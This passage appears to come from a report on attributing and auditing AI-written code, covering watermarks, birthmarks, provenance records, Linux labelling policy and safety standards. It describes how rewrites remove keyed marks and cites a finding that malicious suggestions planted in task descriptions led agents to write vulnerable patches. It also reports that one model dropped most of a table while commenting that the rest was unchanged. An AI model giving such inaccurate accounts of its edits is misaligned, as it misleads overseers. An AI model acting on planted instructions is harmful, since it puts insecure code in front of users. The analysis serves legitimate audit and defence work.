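| RoSeMary, Python | Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | Medium | AUROC | 0.97 | 0.73 | 0.5 |
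| RoSeMary, C++ and Java | DeepSeek-Coder-7B | Weak | AUROC | 0.96 | 0.72 and 0.64 | 0.5 |
| SWaRL, HumanEval | Qwen2.5-3B, DeepSeek-Coder-7B | Weak | AUROC | 0.725 | 0.700 and 0.684 | 0.5 |
| SWaRL, MBPP | Qwen2.5-3B, DeepSeek-Coder-7B | Weak | AUROC | 0.904 | 0.819 and 0.884 | 0.5 |
| CLASP | GPT-4o | Medium | Bits read correctly | 98–99.7% | 77–83% | 50% |
| RoCoMark | GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and three others | Strong | AUROC | 0.97 | 0.74 | 0.5 |
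| RoCoMark | GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and three others | Strong | Bits read correctly | about 97% | 75% | 50% |

The same damage gives very different scores on the three measures, so these results don't show that RoCoMark survives rewriting 75% of the time and the 24-bit identifier almost never. Suppose each bit of a four-bit mark has a 75% chance of being right after a rewrite, independently of the others. Bit accuracy is then 75%, but all four bits are right only 0.75⁴ = 32% of the time. A detector that counts matching bits would have an AUROC of 0.76 against unmarked code. If the mark had 24 bits and no error correction, the whole identifier would survive 0.1% of the time.

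Choi and colleagues ran their detector on everything the rewriting model returned, while *RoCoMark* counts only rewrites that still pass the code's tests. The unmarked samples in *RoCoMark* are the original functions, which no model had rewritten, so an auditor would also need the false positive rate on rewritten code that never had a mark.

SrcMarker's results after rewriting varied widely between experiments. When Xu and colleagues used GPT-4o to rewrite Java, JavaScript and C++ code, SrcMarker's bit accuracy was 49% to 51%, about what guessing would give. In the Python experiment with MiMo-V2.5-Pro, a version of SrcMarker retrained for Python recovered all four bits correctly 36% of the time, compared with 6% for guessing.

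After a rewrite, none of these marks is strong evidence about a single function. RoCoMark recovered all four bits in 46% of MiMo-V2.5-Pro's rewrites and found a false match in 4.6% of the unmarked originals. In an audit of 10,000 functions, 100 of which had been marked and then rewritten, it would flag about 46 marked functions and 458 unmarked ones.

Pooling the bits of several functions, as Yang and colleagues do, could give a clearer answer. With ten functions and a bit accuracy of 75%, about 30 of the 40 bits should match, which would happen by chance about one time in 900. But errors in different functions may not be independent, because a model that tends to remove a certain construct will do so in every function.

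### Why birthmarks do better

Birthmarks seem to survive model rewriting much better. In the experiment by Fedorov and colleagues, k-gram birthmarks still matched most Java files to their originals after three language models had paraphrased them.

A birthmark can survive a rewrite that erases a watermark, partly because a birthmark comparison starts from a known original and needs only partial overlap with it. Suppose the original and its rewrite each have 200 distinct 2-grams and share 120 of them, giving a Dice index of 0.6. If unrelated files typically share 60, their Dice index is 0.3, and the rewrite stands out regardless of which 80 of the original's 2-grams it lost. A watermark, however, depends on particular choices being preserved. If the rewriter chooses between `a < b` and `b > a` independently of the original wherever a comparison carries a bit, about half the bits will match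 the watermark by chance, as they would in unmarked code.

A watermark has to use choices that make no difference to the program's result, which a rewriter is most free to change. A birthmark includes operations that the program needs to do its job, such as reading a field and testing whether it is empty. Many of these remain in any version that does the same work. Compilation also helps because it removes layout and local names before the comparison.

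The theorem doesn't rule this out, because it concerns messages unrelated to the program's behaviour. But the features most likely to survive are those the task requires. These are also the most likely to appear in an independent program for the same task, so they are better evidence of what the program does than of where it came from.

No study has compared the two methods on the same rewritten code. The birthmark experiment used compiled Java, prompts that asked for changes in syntax and structure, and unrelated files for comparison. Choi and colleagues used Python source, a plain request to refactor, and mostly older models. These differences may partly explain the gap between the results.

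CLASP comes closest to a direct test because it reads a watermark by comparing code with a stored original, as birthmarking does. On unattacked Java functions, it read 99.7% of the bits correctly with the original and 52.0% without it. The second figure comes from asking a model to guess the bits directly, so a detector trained for the task might do better. Still, an owner who relies on CLASP has to keep every original and find the right one, and could then compare the two programs without a watermark.

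### Marks carried in behaviour

A mark that changes what the program does falls outside the theorem's first premise. *What Survives Self-Evolution* (Li, Li et al., 2026) tested this idea on agent harnesses, the prompts and tool code that turn a model into an agent. Harnesses are valuable and can leak. After a packaging error, the 512,000 lines of Claude Code's harness spread through public repositories within hours.

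In the study's scenario, a plagiarist feeds a leaked harness to a self-evolver, a program that uses a language model to rewrite the files repeatedly and keeps versions based on their scores. The plagiarist then sells the best version as an original product. Nobody tries to remove the mark, but the model keeps rewriting the file that contains it. The harness's owner can use the copy as a customer and watch what it does, but cannot see its code.

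The test agent plays a text game in which it has to find household objects. Its tool file contains a table of the kinds of furniture where each of 61 types of object usually turns up, which the researchers estimated from 3,493 public games. Where several kinds of furniture are almost equally likely, the owner's secret key sets their order. With one key, an agent looking for an apple tries side tables first, then fridges, then dining tables. To check a suspect agent, the owner watches it play at least 40 games and tests whether its search order fits the owner's key better than 199 other keys.

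The design gives the self-evolver a reason to keep the table, because the table raises the agent's success rate from 83.6% to 88.2%. The order among near-ties has no measurable effect on success, so a rewriter that keeps the table's rows has no reason to reorder them and usually leaves their order unchanged.

The researchers found the key in 62 of 76 copies whose marked file had changed at least once on the way to the final version. The result depended heavily on which model did the rewriting:

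| Self-evolver | Rewriting model | Copies with the key |
|---|---|---|
| GEPA | Qwen3.6 | 34 of 35 |
| GEPA | Llama-3.3-70B | 7 of 7 |
| GEPA | gpt-6-luna | 6 of 8 |
| GEPA | gpt-oss-120b | 0 of 6 |
| ShinkaEvolve | Qwen3.6 | 15 of 20 |

Llama copied the file almost word for word. gpt-oss-120b left out most of the table and added a comment that the rest was unchanged, and GEPA saved that shortened file as the new version. GEPA also rewrote the harness's whole prompt, so a conventional green-list watermark in the prompt did not survive in any of 12 copies.

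A plagiarist can remove the key without knowing it exists by asking for the right change. When Li and colleagues asked models to make the tools more general or remove fixed data, Qwen3.6 lost the table in 75% to 100% of rewrites and gpt-6-luna lost it every time. A plagiarist who knows the scheme can also shuffle the near-ties with no measurable loss.

This weakness is hard to avoid. A program can carry a secret message only in behaviour that could be different without harming the result, so whoever rewrites the program can safely change that behaviour too. Attaching the message to something useful, like the table, protects it only from rewriters who don't know where it is.

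Here a keyed mark identified 112 of 127 altered copies, while a comparison without a key found 78. For the second method, the researchers compared the agents' behaviour directly, as a dynamic birthmark does, with a threshold strict enough to clear every harness they had built independently from the same public games. Independent harnesses resemble one another because they use the same data, and only the key separates them. The key gave a false match in 35 of 6,268 tests on independent harnesses, but in none when the researchers compared it with 100,000 other keys instead of 199. To support a claim of ownership, the owner also needs a record that they chose the key before releasing the harness.

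The positive results come from a single game. In a second setting, telephone support, the key determined the order of items on a checklist that had no measurable value to the agent. GEPA changed the checklist in all 38 edits it accepted, and only a copy whose marked file had never changed still showed the key.

Ordinary functions offer less room for such marks. In the sensor function, the only free choices are those the request left open, such as how to treat NaN or what to return when no reading is valid. An owner could encode a bit in these choices, but in a critical system, reviewers would want the specification to settle both, which would leave no room for the mark.

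### What "written by" means after a rewrite

When one author writes a function from scratch, that author chooses its wording, its method and the details of its behaviour. A rewrite can divide these between authors, so even a perfect detector would leave unclear which of the three its answer refers to.

Suppose a programmer writes V0 by hand and asks a watermarking model to refactor it, and the model returns V4. (V4 is too short to carry a reliable mark, but the same reasoning applies to a longer file.) A watermark detector that finds the model's mark and an AI-code detector that classifies V4 as machine-written are both right in the sense that the model chose V4's tokens. But V4 derives from the programmer's code, and the programmer decided that the function should skip impossible readings and return `None` if nothing is left. It would be a mistake to conclude from the mark that no person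 designed the function, or that the programmer passed off a model's work as their own. Anthropic avoids this mistake by describing a positive result as meaning that Claude probably processed the text at some point. A mark added to finished code establishes even less, because anyone with the key can add it to a file that a person wrote.

Suppose model A wrote V0 and model B rewrote it as V4. Model attribution will probably identify B, since V4 has B's style and any watermark B adds. That is correct for the wording, but it may point to the wrong model after a failure. The team didn't specify what to return when no reading is valid, and A wrote `return None`. If another part of the system later crashes because it expected a number, the fault began with A. B kept `return None` only because it was instructed to preserve behaviour. To find the same fault elsewhere, the company should search A's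 output.

If B had introduced the fault, for example by replacing the range check with one that accepts NaN, the company should search B's output instead. B's style and watermark would look the same whether or not B had introduced the fault. Comparing V4 with V0 would show whether it had, if somebody had kept V0.

Failing to find A's mark barely changes the odds that A wrote an earlier version of the code. After a rewrite by one of the four better models that Choi and colleagues tested, the mark is unreadable at least 98.4% of the time, and it is also absent from code that A never touched. If detectors find both models' marks, both models probably handled the code, but the marks do not show which handled it first.

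## Records kept beside the code

If the team that used models A and B had recorded what each model did, an auditor would not have to work it out from the finished code. Developers and their tools can keep such records in commit messages, data attached to commits, agent session logs and signed statements about files. Each record describes a specific item, such as a commit or a file, and helps an auditor only while someone can still connect that item to the code under examination.

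### What each record describes

A commit trailer is a labelled line at the end of a commit message, such as `Assisted-by: LLM`. In *Documenting AI-generated code commits* (2026), Diomidis Spinellis proposes trailers that record the tool, the model, the prompts, the token count and what the AI did, such as design or bug-fixing. He expects them to help a team diagnose an old fault and find others with a similar cause. But a trailer applies to the whole commit, so if a commit contains both V0 and a test that a person wrote, the trailer does not show which lines came from the model.

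Line-level attribution is more precise. Git AI, an open-source extension to git, runs each time a coding agent edits a file. It compares the file with its last saved state and marks the new lines as the agent's. If a developer edits the file between the agent's turns, Git AI marks the lines the developer changed as human. When someone commits the work, Git AI stores these marks in a git note, which git keeps outside the commit and finds by the commit's identifier. If V0 were the only code in a new file, `sensor.py`, the note would assign lines 1 to 9 to one session and name the agent, the model and the human author.

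A session log contains the conversation, including the prompts and the model's replies. Git AI keeps logs out of the repository and puts only a link in the note. The log may be on the developer's computer, Git AI's servers or the company's own servers. If someone deletes the log, the note still identifies the model, but the auditor can no longer read what the developer asked for.

An attestation is a signed statement about a software artifact, such as a file or package, identified by its hash. The in-toto project defines a format for recording each step in making software. SLSA sets graded requirements for build records, and Sigstore provides signing and a public log of signatures. *Witness* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes a tool that works with all three. A developer runs the build command through Witness, which records the input files, the command and the output files, and then signs the record.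 A separate signed policy lists the required steps and the keys that may sign each one. Witness reports a failure if the software does not comply with the policy.

### What hashes and signatures prove

A hash function turns a file of any length into a number of fixed length. With SHA-256, a common choice, the hash of `hello` begins 2cf24dba and the hash of `Hello` begins 185f8db3. The two words differ in one byte, but the function mixes every part of the input into the whole result, so about half of the 256 output bits typically change. A near match between two hashes therefore doesn't show that the files are similar. V1 behaves exactly like V0, but a single changed space is enough to stop it from matching an attestation for V0. This sensitivity also makes the attestation useful, because nobody can substitute a different file unnoticed.

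Git also identifies each commit by a hash of its files, message, author, dates and the identifier of the preceding commit. A rebase therefore changes the identifier even if every file stays the same, and a note stored under the old identifier is not attached to the new commit unless a tool copies it.

A person signs a statement with a private key, and anyone with the matching public key can check the signature. A valid signature proves that somebody with the private key signed exactly those bytes, but not that the statement is true. A developer can paste V0 from a chatbot and sign the commit, and the signature will be valid. Another developer could write V0 by hand and sign a statement that a model wrote it. A build service can accurately confirm which commit it compiled without having any information about who wrote the code.

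The evidence also depends on keeping the signing keys secure. In the Witness tutorial that Pogorelec describes, one key signs both the build record and the policy. If a real project did the same, someone who stole that key could forge both the evidence and the rules for judging it.

### From the first commit to the compiled program

Suppose the agent's commit of `sensor.py` has an `Assisted-by` trailer and a Git AI note, and the company has signed an attestation for the file. In the table below, the entries for trailers and attestations follow from how git and hashes work, while those for Git AI mostly repeat its makers' claims.| Step | Commit trailer | Git AI note | Attestation for `sensor.py` |
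|---|---|---|---|
| Squash | kept if the new message repeats it | makers say it merges into the new note | still matches |
| Rebase | kept | makers say it moves to the new commit | matches unless the newer base changes the file |
| Copy to a second repository | left behind | left behind | matches only an exact copy of the file |
| Formatting | stays on the old commit | makers aim to preserve it | broken |
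| Refactoring | stays on the old commit | makers aim to preserve it | broken |
| Packaging | left behind | left behind | matches the file inside, not the package |
| Compilation | left behind | left behind | broken |

As described earlier, Rahman and colleagues measured how often projects squash, copy and reformat code, but they did not measure how often a trailer, note or attestation survives these steps.

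Git AI's makers say that it updates the notes within 5 to 100 milliseconds of a rebase, a squash or a similar operation. They list `git mv`, `git replace` and `filter-branch` as gaps. They treat merges made on a hosting site's web page separately, presumably because the site, not the developer's computer, creates the new commit. The distinction matters because many projects squash their pull requests on the hosting site. The product's home page, *Track AI Code all the way to production*, calls the attribution accurate but gives no error rate.

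`git blame -w`, which ignores whitespace, can still credit V1's eight lines of code to the original commit after a formatter has run. Git AI aims to carry attribution through reformatting, according to its version 1.0 announcement. The result may depend on who runs the formatter, because Git AI marks lines as the agent's after an agent runs a shell command. An agent that reformats a hand-written file could therefore get credit for the person's lines.

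If a developer refactors V0 into V3 by hand, only the function header and the comment stay the same. A perfect line-level record would correctly show that the agent wrote those two lines and the developer typed the rest, but it would not show that the whole function derives from the agent's.

If a developer pastes V0 into a second repository that also uses Git AI, the tool would apparently mark the lines as human-written, because it attributes edits made between an agent's turns to a human. This false record is worse than no record, because an auditor may believe it.

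Packaging and compilation don't preserve git's records, but a build tool can sign an attestation that names both the source commit and the compiled file's hash. An auditor can then trace the file to the commit, the commit to the note, and the note to the session log. A signed record of the formatter's run could similarly link V1's hash to V0's. However, a developer who refactors by hand runs no single command that a tool could record, and an auditor can't follow these records past a missing link.

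### How long the recorded lines last

Even a perfect record of lines 1 to 9 goes out of date when someone edits them. How soon agents' code is edited, compared with human code, depends heavily on how researchers measure it. In their November 2026 study, Rahman and colleagues varied nine measurement choices on the same lines they had used in their first study. Those lines were added to 215 projects by 2,802 merged pull requests.

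The studies compare the groups using a hazard ratio, the rate at which agent lines change divided by the rate for human lines. A ratio of 0.8 means that, at any moment, an unchanged agent line is 20% less likely to change than an unchanged human line. The ratio was 0.83 in the first study's main analysis, which counted each pull request equally and compared code only within the same project. It was 0.76 for agents that a developer supervises, such as Copilot, and 0.95 for Devin, which works more independently, but the Devin figure was too close to 1 to count as a difference.

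The result also depends on whether the analysis treats lines as independent. If one commit reorganises a project and changes 5,000 of Devin's lines, treating them as independent counts one decision as 5,000 pieces of evidence. When Rahman and colleagues analysed lines this way, 15 of 22 comparisons across projects showed that Devin's code changed sooner than human code. When they allowed for lines in the same project changing together, only three did, no more than when they shuffled the labels at random. No comparison within projects showed a difference.

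Copied third-party files can also distort the comparison. When every line counted equally, including third-party and generated files raised the share of human lines that had changed from 30.1% to 50.3%, while the share for agents stayed at about 23%. When every pull request counted equally, the human share rose only from 34.5% to 34.8%. The merge date also affected the comparison. Among pull requests merged from 16 May 2025 onwards, Devin's code changed later than human code, with a ratio of 0.61.

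The result for supervised agents was more stable. Their code outlasted human code in more comparisons than expected by chance, and the opposite result appeared only when the study tracked blocks of lines by line number. Most of this code came from Copilot, so the finding may not hold for other agents.

This helps explain why earlier studies disagree. Rahman and colleagues cite a study by Popescu and colleagues, which found that human-written lines survived longer than those of all five agents it examined, and one by Xia and Miller, which found similar rates for agents and people. Rahman and colleagues repeated five published designs on their own data, and each result changed when they altered a single choice.

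Labels can distort the results. In the first study, software sorted later commits by purpose, partly by searching for words such as "auth", which suggest security work. When the search allowed partial matches, "auth" also matched the trailer `Co-authored-by`, which many agents add. This made preventive maintenance seem to account for 29.7% of the commits that changed agents' code, compared with 18.8% for human code. With whole-word matching, the two groups had almost the same mix of purposes.

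The studies themselves depend on labels, because their dataset identifies agents from branch names, bot accounts and co-author lines. Removing the audited pull requests that were labelled as agent work but written by a person left the main result almost unchanged. That check cannot detect unlabelled agent code, which stays in the human group.

For an auditor, the fact that both groups of code change often matters more than which one changes sooner. People made most of the changes to agents' code however the changes were measured, so a record that stops at the merge will miss a growing human contribution.

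### Labelling rules in the Linux kernel

Linux, one of the largest open-source projects, changed its rules on labelling AI-assisted code twice in 2026. According to It's FOSS's *AI Code Gets Approved in the Linux Kernel… But With Strings Attached* (2026), the first written policy appeared with Linux 7.0. It asked contributors to add an `Assisted-by` trailer to patches made with AI help, originally naming the agent and model version. It also barred AI agents from adding `Signed-off-by`, the trailer with which a person certifies the right to submit the code. Sasha Levin, who drafted the policy after a meeting of maintainers, had not committed to enforcing it.

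In July 2026 the kernel developer Christian Brauner proposed replacing the agent and model names in `Assisted-by` trailers with `LLM`. Brauner argued that naming models gave their makers free advertising and added little useful information. The proposal, *[PATCH RFC] coding-assistants*, also argued that a plain label would still prompt reviewers to look carefully. When asking other developers for their views, Corbet (2026) noted in *[PATCH] coding-assistants* that at least one maintainer was already deleting the trailers before applying patches. By September, *AI Coding Assistants* in the Linux kernel documentation specified only `Assisted-by: LLM`, which records that a model helped but doesn't identify it.

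The maintainers decided in October to drop the requirement, and the Linux kernel documentation no longer has a section on attribution. According to a report quoted in LPAR's *Corporate Linux* (2026), they still want to know how contributors make their patches, but suggest putting this in the cover letter, the email that introduces a series of patches. Git does not store that email with the commits, so an auditor who has only the repository would not see it.

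LPAR objects that when someone finds a serious defect, it will be hard to tell whether a model wrote the faulty code. LPAR is right about what the commit history loses, although the old trailers were already incomplete. Linus Torvalds, who leads the kernel project, opposes banning AI coding tools (Linuxiac, *Linus Torvalds Rejects AI Coding Bans as Linux Rethinks Disclosure Rules*, 2026), so the kernel will probably gain more unlabelled AI-assisted code.

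The kernel project still requires a person to review the code, sign it and take full responsibility for it, so an auditor can find out who is responsible for a patch. A missing `Assisted-by` trailer was weak evidence of human authorship before October, but it is no longer evidence of it at all.

### Signed records of an agent's work

In July 2026, the TODO Group, an organisation for the offices that manage companies' open-source work, noted that existing build records may not show whether a model was used, what instructions it had or how closely a person reviewed the result. One idea the group discusses is an AI bill of materials, which would add this information to the usual list of a product's components. It leaves open the scope, terminology and governance of such a bill.

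The group's example is OpenFab, an experimental open-source system. It turns a request into a specification with criteria that a computer can check. For the sensor function, one criterion might be that it returns 15 for readings of 10, 20 and 999 with limits of 0 and 100. OpenFab then writes or changes the code and runs the checks. If they pass, it uses in-toto, SLSA and Sigstore to produce a signed attestation that records how it made the code. A project can also require, say, two of three named reviewers to approve the result before anyone merges it, and the record then includes their approvals. The attestations come with the repository, so an auditor can check them offline.

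An auditor cannot confirm such a record by repeating the prompt, because the model may return different code the second time. The TODO Group argues that people can instead verify the finished artifact and the process around it. That is useful, but OpenFab also writes the criteria its code has to meet. If those criteria omit what happens to NaN, the code could pass every check and still mishandle a failed reading. The group describes a demonstration but gives no test results.

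A signed record may still be vulnerable if its owner can delete it or sign a replacement. *EVM-Anchored Provenance for AI-Assisted Code Evolution* describes an October 2026 experiment that addresses this with a public blockchain, a ledger whose entries no single party can easily rewrite. The system records each step of an agent's session, including the prompt and the edit, and puts each record's hash on the ledger with a sequence number. Outsiders can then detect if someone changes, reorders or deletes a record.

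The ledger cannot show whether a record was true when it was made. Suppose a company records in January that model A wrote V0. If V0 fails in March and the company changes the record to blame model B, the hash will no longer match. But if the company falsely names model B in January, the ledger will preserve the false record. The paper acknowledges this gap and says closing it takes other controls, such as signing the data where the session takes place.

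The experiment used only 50 artificial records on a local simulator and 14 on a public test network, all submitted by the paper's author. The estimated cost was about a fifth to a third of a US cent per record. The stored prompts and edits are permanent and public by default, so a password in a prompt could stay exposed. For companies that only need to prove when a record existed, the paper recommends older services, including Sigstore's public log, as cheaper and more mature.

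### Missing, deleted and forged records

Developers can leave out a label, delete it later or write a false one. *Tracybot*, a June 2026 thesis by Khval, Albu and colleagues, cites research showing that most developers acknowledge using AI but few explicitly credit it for code. One reason is that people tend to report what they think will make a good impression.

Khval and colleagues built a tool that records AI use automatically. It works with the coding agent OpenCode, saves snapshots of the project and links the resulting lines of code to the prompts that led to them. It also groups planning prompts with the prompt that produced the code, so a reviewer can see why the developer wanted the change.

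The evaluation of Tracybot consisted of a focus group of seven and a survey of 24 people, most of them students. The survey participants judged screenshots, and 17 rated the interface positively for being intuitive. The ratings show that people liked the idea, but not that the tool credits the right lines. The study lists attribution as a remaining problem, along with storage and the risk that managers will use the records to monitor developers, which gives developers a reason to switch such a tool off.

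Automatic capture also misses code that doesn't come through the agent. If a developer copies V0 from a chat window, for example, the agent's plugin can't record it. In the same survey, 22 participants used chat assistants and only 15 used agents that generate code.

Companies can install Git AI on every developer's computer, which makes omissions less likely. Four Signals' *Same mission, bigger stage* (2026) reports that OpenAI hired Git AI's founders in September 2026 to work on its coding agent, Codex. Their job is to help companies measure what they gain from coding agents. OpenAI therefore employs the founders of a tool that also tracks code written by competing agents, including Claude Code and Cursor. Git AI is open source and stores its notes in an open format, so outsiders can inspect both.

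Deletion is harder to prevent, because anyone with enough access to a repository can rewrite its commit messages and notes. A company can keep signed copies elsewhere and refuse to build any commit that lacks a record. These measures make missing records obvious, but a developer in a hurry might respond by recording a model's code as human-written.

Signing code when it is generated would make false claims about a model harder. The model's provider could hash each piece of code the model produces and sign the hash with a key that developers do not have. A valid signature would show that the provider's service had output exactly that code, but not that the model had composed it. A user could get a genuine signature for a human-written function by asking the model to repeat it unchanged. A user could also hide the model's role by adding one space, which would change the hash, so the lack of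 a matching signature would not show that code had been written without the model.

### Reconnecting copied code with its record

If a record still exists but nothing links it to the code, an auditor can try to match the two by content. aigit, a small tool for Python developers, does this by indexing the session logs on a developer's computer and matching them to the git history. It then shows which commits introduced AI-generated code and which prompts produced it. So far it supports only Claude Code, and it cannot trace code whose logs have been deleted.

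An exact search can find reformatted code if the record contains a hash of the AST as well as the file hash, because V0 and V1 have the same tree. Normalising the names before hashing the AST would also match a version that differed only in its names, but not V2 or V3.

For those versions, the auditor needs one of the similarity searches described earlier. This is much easier than searching all public code, because the auditor can limit the search to the company's own session logs. For a compiled program, the auditor can compile the logged code and compare its birthmark with the program's.

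A match restores only a likely link, because another session could have produced nearly the same function. The auditor also has to check whether the function first appeared in the prompt or in the model's reply. If it was already in the prompt, the auditor has to look for an earlier source.

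## Auditing agent-written code in critical systems

Linking a shipped function to an agent's session takes work, and how much of that work is worthwhile depends on what the auditor wants to know. In a critical system, where a failure can injure people or interrupt an essential service, an auditor usually has one of four purposes:

| Purpose | What the auditor needs to know | Evidence that can supply it |
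|---|---|---|
| Finding every copy of a flawed output | which shipped code derives from it | the saved output, a similarity search and a test that triggers the flaw |
| Directing review | which code is more likely to be faulty or has had less checking | labels, detectors, and records of tests and reviews |
| Establishing responsibility | who requested, approved and released the code | signed commits, approvals and session logs |
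| Reconstructing an incident | what the model received, what it produced and what changed afterwards | session logs, repository history and build attestations |

An AI-code detector is useful mainly for directing review, where a wrong flag leads only to an unnecessary second look. It can't pick out the copies of a flawed function, because it would also flag other machine-written code. Nor can it establish who is responsible, and a wrong flag could lead people to blame the wrong person.

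Reconstructing an incident is the most demanding purpose, because much of the evidence exists only if somebody saved it at the time. In an example from *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, an agent's change passes its tests and reaches the reviewer as a compact diff, but the record may not show whether the tests exercised the relevant behaviour or whether the reviewer saw the riskiest decisions. Neither the agent nor the reviewer inspects the whole of a large codebase, so a reviewer will lack this evidence unless the surrounding tools record it.

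### How much code models write

Labels and detectors are less useful for directing review when models write most of the code, as they already do at some companies. According to Anthropic's prospectus for its stock-market listing, Claude made more than 90% of contributions to the company's code in September 2026. From July to September, the average engineer contributed more than 45 times as much code per day as in 2024. Montoro (2026), in *Claude escribió más del 90% del código de Anthropic en septiembre*, points out that the prospectus does not define a contribution, which could be a line, an edit or a set of changes. It also does not state how much of the code reached production without human edits.

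Google said in April 2026 that AI generated 75% of its new code, up from 50% the previous autumn, according to EconoTimes' *Google Says AI Generated 75% of Its New Code* (2026). Engineers still had to approve that code. The same article reports a survey by the company Sonar, in which 1,149 technology professionals estimated that AI had generated or significantly assisted 42% of their code in 2025.

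Counts of AI use in public projects are much lower. AI World's *AI agents are increasingly writing open source software code* (2026) covers one million repositories of critical open-source software, where the share of pull requests with an agent as co-author rose from 2% in October 2025 to 10% in May 2026. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined 2,135 repositories from 224 organisations that work on AI and found traceable AI use in 17% of pull requests by mid-2026.

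These figures measure different things, so the gap between 10% and 90% does not show how much AI-written code lacks a label. Companies that develop models probably use them more than most open-source projects do. But the public counts include only code that carries some trace of AI, and *Comprehension Audits* treats its 17% as a minimum.

### One detector, two codebases

Suppose an auditor runs a detector on a control system with 100,000 functions. The detector catches 42.8% of the model-written functions and wrongly flags 1% of the human-written ones, as in the re-test of the STONE watermark. Suppose also that every model-written function was watermarked, which is generous. The results depend heavily on how many functions a model wrote:

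| | 10% model-written | 90% model-written |
|---|---|---|
| Model-written functions | 10,000 | 90,000 |
| Correctly flagged | 4,280 | 38,520 |
| Human-written but flagged | 900 | 100 |
| Share of flags that are right | 83% | 99.7% |
| Model-written functions missed | 5,720 | 51,480 |
| Share of unflagged functions that are model-written | 6% | 84% |

In the second system, nearly every flag is right, but someone who assumed that a model wrote every function would be right 90% of the time. The greater danger is treating the unflagged functions as human-written, because a model wrote 84% of them.

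A missing flag is weak evidence that a human wrote the code. The detector leaves 57.2% of model-written functions and 99% of human-written functions unflagged, so a missing flag multiplies the odds of model authorship by 0.572 / 0.99, or 0.58. If the odds were nine to one before the scan, they are still about five to one after it.

The two rates come from unaltered solutions to short programming exercises, so an auditor would have to measure both on code like the system's own before relying on them.

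Records of AI use are also incomplete. In *Detecting AI Coding Agents in Open Source*, Khosravani and Mockus (2026) searched more than 180 million repositories for traces of agents in configuration files, commit messages, author names and bot accounts. A separate count based on pull requests missed 79% of the Claude Code adopters they had found through commits, while the commits revealed almost none of the adopters of OpenAI's Codex. The absence of a watermark, a machine-like style or a label therefore does not show that a person wrote the code.

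### What reviewers do with a label

A label could still direct review if it helped people find faults. Tang, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *A Study on Developer Behaviors for Validating and Repairing LLM-Generated Code*, tested this by asking 28 people, most of them students, to check and repair three small Java projects. GitHub Copilot had written the code from prompts that the researchers designed to produce faults. The researchers told half of the participants that a model had written the code. Of the 14 who were not told, 11 said afterwards that they had not realised it. The study included no human-written code for comparison, so it does not show how well people can tell the two apart when they try.

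The participants who knew fixed 57.7% of the faults on average, compared with 44.6% for the others. They did better on eight of the 12 faults, equally well on three and worse on one. They also reported more effort and spent longer looking at the code.

The reason they did better is less clear. They asked Copilot for help about 11 times per task, compared with six for the other group, but that difference could be due to chance. Every project also contained faults, so anything that made participants more suspicious would probably have helped. In ordinary work, much of the code is correct, and extra suspicion would sometimes waste time.

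In *Same Scrutiny, More Time*, Khojah, Gomes de Oliveira Neto and colleagues (2026) separated the effect of an AI label from that of the code itself. They asked 32 practitioners from 20 organisations to review four Python files based on code that people had written before October 2021. Some parts carried a false label that named a fictional AI tool and gave a prompt. Participants spent up to 60% longer on labelled code, but their eye movements did not indicate a more thorough review. Twenty said they judged labelled and unlabelled code by the same criteria. Fourteen used the prompt, either as a requirement to check the code against or as background.

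The researchers did not measure how many faults the participants found, so the extra time may not have improved the reviews. But the result gives some support to Christian Brauner's argument that a plain `LLM` label would still make the Linux kernel's reviewers look carefully. It also suggests a prompt helps reviewers more than a model's name does.

The effect of a label would probably shrink as more code carried one. If 90% of a system were labelled and reviewers spent 60% longer on each labelled part, their total time would rise by 54%. If they had no extra time but divided it in the same proportions, each labelled part would get only about 4% more time than before, and each unlabelled part would get 35% less. The unlabelled parts would include any model-written code whose label had been lost.

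Reviewers' time is already short. Chen and Stratton (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, studied 300 million work events at 718 firms and found that after firms adopted coding agents, reviews took longer and drew more comments, and a larger share of changes needed revision. Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026) report in *How employment is changing at Anthropic* that by August 2026, the company's interactive agents worked six hours for every hour that employees worked. Even non-technical employees would need half their working week to read everything their agents produced.

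Some teams respond by reviewing less. *Comprehension Audits* found that the share of pull requests formally reviewed by a person other than the author had fallen, both with and without detected AI use. The two groups had similar review rates when every contributor counted equally, so an auditor of these projects can't assume that unlabelled code was reviewed more carefully.

### What to record when models write most of the code

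Knowing that a model wrote a faulty function helps in the search for similar faults when it rules out most of the code. In a system of 100,000 functions, 90% of them model-written, it still leaves 90,000 candidates. If ten model releases each wrote an equal share of those, identifying the release narrows the search to 9,000 functions, and identifying the session may narrow it to a few dozen.

The instructions a model received can matter more than which release of the model was used. *The Data Problem in Software Vulnerability Analysis* (Nong, Du and colleagues, 2026) cites measurements showing that, with no attacker involved, between 4.3% and 6.0% of working patches written by agents contained a security vulnerability. The share rose to 40.7% when someone added a malicious suggestion to the problem description. The finished patch might not reveal that suggestion, but a saved copy of the description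 would, and it would also show which other patches the same text could have influenced.

A test record is useful if it shows which requirement each test covers and which version of the code it ran on. A bare "passed" is not enough, because working code can still be vulnerable. By the figures that Nong and colleagues cite, 430 to 600 of 10,000 working patches would be vulnerable even without an attacker.

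Auditors need the review record to show whether the reviewer could block the change, as well as whether a review took place. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* distinguishes advisory reviews, which let a change go ahead even if the reviewer rejects it, from effective gates, which stop a rejected change.

### What safety standards require

The main standards for safety-critical software do not distinguish between human-written and model-written code. They either predate coding agents or have no special provisions for them. They mainly require developers to trace the code to its requirements and show that it meets them.

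Aviation authorities accept DO-178C (2011) as a way to show that airborne software meets their rules. It has as many as 71 objectives, depending on how severe the consequences of a failure are. Developers must link system requirements to software requirements and then to source code, in both directions. These links expose code that serves no requirement, such as V2's unused counter, regardless of who added it. At the most critical level, tests must also show that each condition in a decision can independently affect the decision's outcome.

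For the most critical software, 30 of the objectives require independence, which in verification means that someone other than the developer does the checking. Coding agents can weaken this safeguard. If one engineer has a model write a function and another has the same model write the tests, two people have taken part, but the model may have misread the requirement in the same way both times. To check for this, an auditor has to know which model produced each part.

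DO-178C requires developers to qualify a tool (show that it is reliable enough for its job) if it replaces or reduces a required activity and nobody verifies its output. A team therefore has to qualify a coding agent only if it wants to skip some of the verification of the agent's code, and qualification would be hard for a model that can give different answers to the same request.

IEC 61508 is the general standard for electronic safety systems, and many industries have adapted it. Its 2010 edition recommends linking safety requirements to design and tests in both directions, most strongly at the higher safety levels. It also comes closest to requiring a record of where code came from. When a tool's output can end up in the executable program, developers must record the tool and its version, how they used it, including the options they chose, and the items it generated.

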